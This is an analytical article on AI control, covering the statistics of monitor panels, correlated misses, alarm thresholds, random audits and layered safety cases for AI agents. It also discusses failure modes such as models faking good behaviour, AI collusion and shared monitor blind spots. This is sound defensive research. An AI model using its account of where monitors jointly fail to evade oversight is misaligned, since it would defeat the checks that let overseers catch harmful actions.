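Ville's inequality replaces independence with an assumption about every harmless step, given the past. In its general form, the assumption is that the expected loss at each step, given the past, stays at or below a set level. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, a 2025 paper on detecting when a deployed model's error rate rises, uses this form. For the monitor above, the chance of a wrong flag must never exceed 5%, even just after another wrong flag. A measured average of 5% over many harmless steps doesn't establish this.

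Retries can break the condition. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of new harmless commands, and after each wrong flag the agent retries the command three times and gets flagged every time. This produces four flags in a row, and *M* reaches 100 if they start within the first six steps. That happens in about 26% of harmless sessions of at least nine steps, although the operator expected at most 1%. Leaving *M* unchanged on repeated commands would restore the guarantee, as long as new commands still meet the 5% limit.

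Differences between users can also invalidate it. If the monitor flags 20% of a security researcher's harmless steps, *M* will usually reach 100 within a few dozen steps, just as in a dangerous session. The operator has to set the limit for the most suspicious-looking work that the system should allow, which delays the detection of real attacks.

The threshold that Sadhuka and colleagues set from data requires independent harmless sessions that resemble those in deployment, though it doesn't require a limit for each step. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent sessions, and a calibration set with no sessions from security researchers can't show how often the monitor would stop them.

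Sadhuka and colleagues note that their test can also be reversed to control misses. A monitor would clear a session once it had accumulated enough evidence that the session was harmless, and the test would limit how often it cleared a bad one. But that limit depends on knowing how bad sessions behave, and an attacker can choose to behave differently.

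## Choosing the threshold and the panel when failures are shared

An operator who suspects shared failures can change how many flags are needed to raise the alarm or which monitors are on the panel. The panel of ten has needed six flags so far. If one flag were enough, a bad action would pass only when all ten monitors missed it.

### Six flags or one

Suppose each monitor also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The table shows results at several thresholds, using the beta-binomial and common-cause models for misses. For the last column, we assume that wrong flags follow a beta-binomial distribution too, with a pairwise correlation of 1/11.

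| Flags needed | Misses, beta-binomial | Misses, common cause | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011% | 1.00% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 1.00% | 0.43% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.060% | 1.00% | 0.011% | 0.68% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 1.10% | 0.00000002% | 0.021% |

If the beta-binomial model is right, lowering the threshold from six flags to one makes misses 2,000 times rarer. But it also stops 7% of harmless actions, so an agent that takes 50 harmless actions would set off three or four false alarms. A threshold of three flags looks like a better compromise. It makes misses 36 times rarer than a threshold of six does, and it stops 0.68% of harmless actions.

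If the common-cause model is right, lowering the threshold only reduces misses from 1.10% to 1.00%, and the operator has to accept false alarms on 7% of harmless actions. Before lowering it, the operator should check how many monitors missed each bad action that got past the panel in testing, because a lower threshold catches actions that five or six monitors missed but not those that all ten missed.

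One flag could send an action to a slower check, while six could block it outright. Escalating 7% of harmless actions is close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed to a second classifier. The slower check then becomes part of the panel, and its misses may overlap with those of the other monitors.

### Dependence bunches false alarms together

Positive dependence lowers the false-alarm rate from 9.6% to 7.0% when one flag is enough to raise an alarm, but raises it at every higher threshold in the table. Harmless actions get an average of 0.1 wrong flags each with or without dependence, but dependence concentrates those flags on fewer actions, so more actions get several. If the monitors' wrong flags coincide completely, 1% of harmless actions get all ten flags and the rest get none, so the false-alarm rate is 1% at every threshold.

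Misses cluster in the same way, but under the one-flag rule this hurts the operator. One wrong monitor is enough to cause a false alarm, but the panel misses a failure only when all ten monitors miss it, which dependence makes more likely.

Pollanen gets this the wrong way round for false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. He assumes that different people's alerts are independent, and remarks that positive dependence, for instance from a large gathering, would make at least one false alert more likely than he calculates. In fact it would make it less likely. If two people each have a chance *q* of a false alert, then

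P(at least one alert) = 2*q* − P(both),

and positive dependence increases P(both). The same is true for a million people whose alerts are positively associated in the usual statistical sense, because the chance that nobody gets an alert is then at least as high as under independence.

Suppose one screening in ten coincides with a gathering and produces 2,260 false alerts, and the other nine produce none. The average is still 226 per screening, but the chance of at least one false alert falls from near certainty to 10%. What gets worse is the workload. A team that can review 500 alerts per screening would always cope if alerts were independent, because the total would stay close to 226. Here it would be swamped one time in ten. (A gathering could also raise each person's own chance of an alert. The average would then go up, but because *q* had changed, not because of the dependence.)

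Pollanen is right about a different kind of dependence, between the attributes of one person. Someone who visits one flagged location is likely to visit others nearby, so the matches are concentrated among fewer people, and more people reach the threshold of 15. For the same reason, correlated monitors give more false alarms when the panel needs six flags.

### More monitors or fewer shared causes

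Suppose the operator keeps the original rule, under which a bad action passes when half or more of the monitors miss it. Under the common-cause model, the possible improvements differ greatly in value:

| Change to the panel of ten | System-miss rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0110 |
| Add ninety monitors | 0.0100 |
| Halve each monitor's separate misses | 0.0100 |
| Halve the shared cause | 0.0061 |

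Neither a bigger panel nor better individual monitors can bring the system-miss rate below the 1% that the shared cause produces. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered guardrails on generative AI, reaches the same conclusion for layers in general and therefore recommends layers that differ in vendor, training data and input type.

Extra monitors are more worthwhile if difficulty varies smoothly, as in the beta-binomial model. An operator who doesn't know which model applies should probably add different kinds of check first, since these can help in both cases.

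### Which kinds of diversity help

**A check that isn't a language model** has the best supporting evidence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labeled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. A Claude Opus judge and a Claude Haiku judge each missed 59 of the 560, including 29 that both missed. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and 12% (7) of the 59 that the Opus judge missed, so they were about as good at catching the Opus judge's misses as they were at catching the rest.

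Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers with equal miss rates, *n* is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases and 2 if they are independent. The two Claude judges come to 1.32, and the Opus judge with the rules comes to 2.06.

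This is encouraging, but Yang didn't test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and anyone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. Some of the test actions had been used to improve the rules. The rules missed 53% of bad actions in a separate set about cloud systems and software supply chains, which they weren't designed for. Even if those misses were independent of the judge's, about half of what the judge missed would still get through. Yang also formally tested whether the rules and judges were close enough to independent, and the test didn't establish that they were.

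An operator choosing a new monitor should consider how many of the current panel's misses it catches, not just its accuracy. In the same study, adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting requests for human review as misses), but the new rules caught no additional action that any group of three judges had missed.

**Different model families** help less. In the coding experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models improved the vote, but by less than half of the gain expected from independent failures. Yang found an even smaller benefit. If a request for review counts as a catch, pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were equivalent to 1.31 to 1.43 independent layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. Using different families doesn't justify multiplying miss rates, but it is still sensible, particularly when one model would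 otherwise write the code, defend it and test it, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about.

There is a strong argument for giving monitors **different evidence**, but little data. If all ten monitors read a transcript that leaves out a command, none can flag it. A monitor that reads the network log or compares files before and after the session might notice the command's effects. Zanolini found that monitors tend to fail together when they read the same evidence, which supports the argument, but an operator would have to measure how much a second source reduces joint misses.

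**People** are the least certain option. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, but they were approving requests in the middle of a coding session, and a reviewer with more time and context might do much better. Yang's results depend on human reviewers, but Yang has no data on them. One judge asked for human review on 47 of the 560 bad actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer always stops the action and 9.8% if the reviewer never does.

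### Random audits

In a random audit, someone examines a fixed share of the actions that raised no alarm. The operator picks them using random numbers that neither the agent nor the monitors can predict. Whether the audit includes an action is then independent of why the monitors missed it, so the operator can multiply probabilities for this step.

A 5% audit would only lower the panel's miss rate under the beta-binomial from 2.17% to 2.06%, even if the auditor caught every bad action in the sample before it could do harm. The audit is much more useful for revealing a weakness that nobody knew about. Suppose all ten monitors share a weakness that has let 45 bad actions through. A 5% audit has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). After finding one, the operator can search the logs for others like it.

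If a 5% audit finds no bad actions, the operator can put a 95% upper limit of 58 on the number the monitors missed, because the audit would have had a 95% chance of including at least one if 59 had passed. This limit holds however the monitors' failures are related, as long as the auditor recognises every bad action.

Audits can take a lot of work because the number of reviews grows with traffic. Auditing 5% of a million unflagged actions takes 50,000 reviews and would catch about two of the 45 misses on average. The operator can save effort by auditing riskier kinds of action more often, but then has to weight each bad action found by one divided by the audit rate for its kind, as in importance sampling.

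If the 45 bad actions all occurred in one session, an audit of 5% of sessions would have only a 5% chance of finding them. Sampling individual actions avoids this problem, but the auditor needs to see enough of the surrounding session to judge each one.

Random selection does not make the auditor's judgement independent of the monitors'. If the auditor has an independent 50% chance of recognising each sampled bad action, the chance of finding at least one of the 45 falls from 90% to 68%. If the auditor has the same weakness as the monitors, that chance falls to zero. A shared weakness is a real danger when the auditor is another language model reading the same transcript. The operator can measure the auditor's miss rate by adding known bad actions to the sample, but only for the kinds of bad action the operator has thought of.

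### How safety standards limit credit for redundancy

Industrial safety engineers have rules about how much risk reduction they can claim from redundancy. The standard IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor, from systematic failures, such as a software bug present in every copy. Failures caused by weaknesses that monitors share are systematic.

The standard gives each element a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, which expresses confidence that its design is free enough of systematic faults for a given level of safety. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains that a redundant combination can claim at most one level more than its weakest element. Two elements at level 2 can reach level 3 together, but even ten can't reach level 4. To claim the extra level, the designer must also show by a common-cause analysis that the elements are independent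 enough.

Kenexis' *systematic safety integrity what you need to know*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, quotes the approaches that the standard suggests for achieving independence, which include using different methods or technologies and avoiding shared parts, shared support systems such as power supplies, and shared maintenance or test procedures. Redundancy between identical devices does not earn an extra level by itself. The guide also disputes some experts' claim that using diverse devices makes systematic failures unlikely. Rausand's lecture slides on safety systems are stricter still, and count a protection layer as independent only if the designer can demonstrate that no common cause could make it fail together with another claimed layer.

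Systematic capability is a judgement about a design, so it doesn't translate directly into a miss rate, but each safety level it refers to differs from the next by a factor of ten in failure probability. If a similar cap applied to the panel of ten, whose monitors each miss 10% of bad actions, the operator could claim a system-miss rate no lower than 1%. That is much more cautious than the 0.16% calculated by assuming independence, but still below the common-cause estimate (1.1%) and the beta-binomial estimate (2.2%).

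### Alignment techniques that fail together

The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) begins with ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. Harm requires all ten to fail, and as with the panel of ten, the chance of that ranges from one in ten billion if the failures are independent to 10% if they always coincide.

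Dung and Mai then examine seven alignment techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from another model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and from a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

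| Condition | Feedback training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Can fail | Can fail | Safe |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Can fail | Safe | Can fail |
| AI systems collude | Can fail, except RLHF | Can fail | Safe |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Can fail | Can fail | Safe |
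| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Can fail | Can fail | Safe |
| Models generalise dangerously from safety training | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

The three kinds of feedback training share nearly all their failure modes, so combining them provides much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. For every condition except dangerous generalisation, Dung and Mai judge at least one of the two to be safe. They therefore recommend more research on whether developers can combine the two, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

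The other two techniques have fewer failure modes but would cost more to use. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and a new model learns from the combined result. The assessment of iterated amplification is inconsistent, because the paper's table marks it as not prone to deception or collusion, while the discussion describes it as possibly prone to both.

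Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It doesn't measure failure rates and can't show how strongly failures are correlated. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions, as monitors can in the partial common-cause model. The table is most useful as a list of shared causes to look for before multiplying failure rates.

### What developers claim for combined layers

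Developers have begun to publish arguments for layered protection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses what AI developers could learn from industries that already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

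OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Evaluating the layers together doesn't require multiplying their success rates.

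The judgement still depends on how the layers' failures are related. OpenAI writes that if one layer fails, others help to prevent harm or alert staff, but this is true only if the others don't fail for the same reason. Sandboxing has an advantage because network restrictions can block a bad action without first detecting that it is bad. But OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

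When layers share failures, a developer can't get their joint miss rate by multiplying their separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the product formula for independent layers and notes that it needs correcting when independence fails. One correction is to measure each layer's miss rate on the bad actions that got past the earlier layers. In Yang's data, the Opus judge missed 59 of 560 bad actions, and the Haiku judge missed 29 of those 59. Multiplying 59/560 by 29/59 gives a joint miss rate of 5.2%, whereas multiplying the two judges' separate miss rates gives 1.1%.

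This method runs out of data quickly. Only seven bad actions got past both the Opus judge and the rules. If a third layer caught all seven, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such actions would still be 35%.
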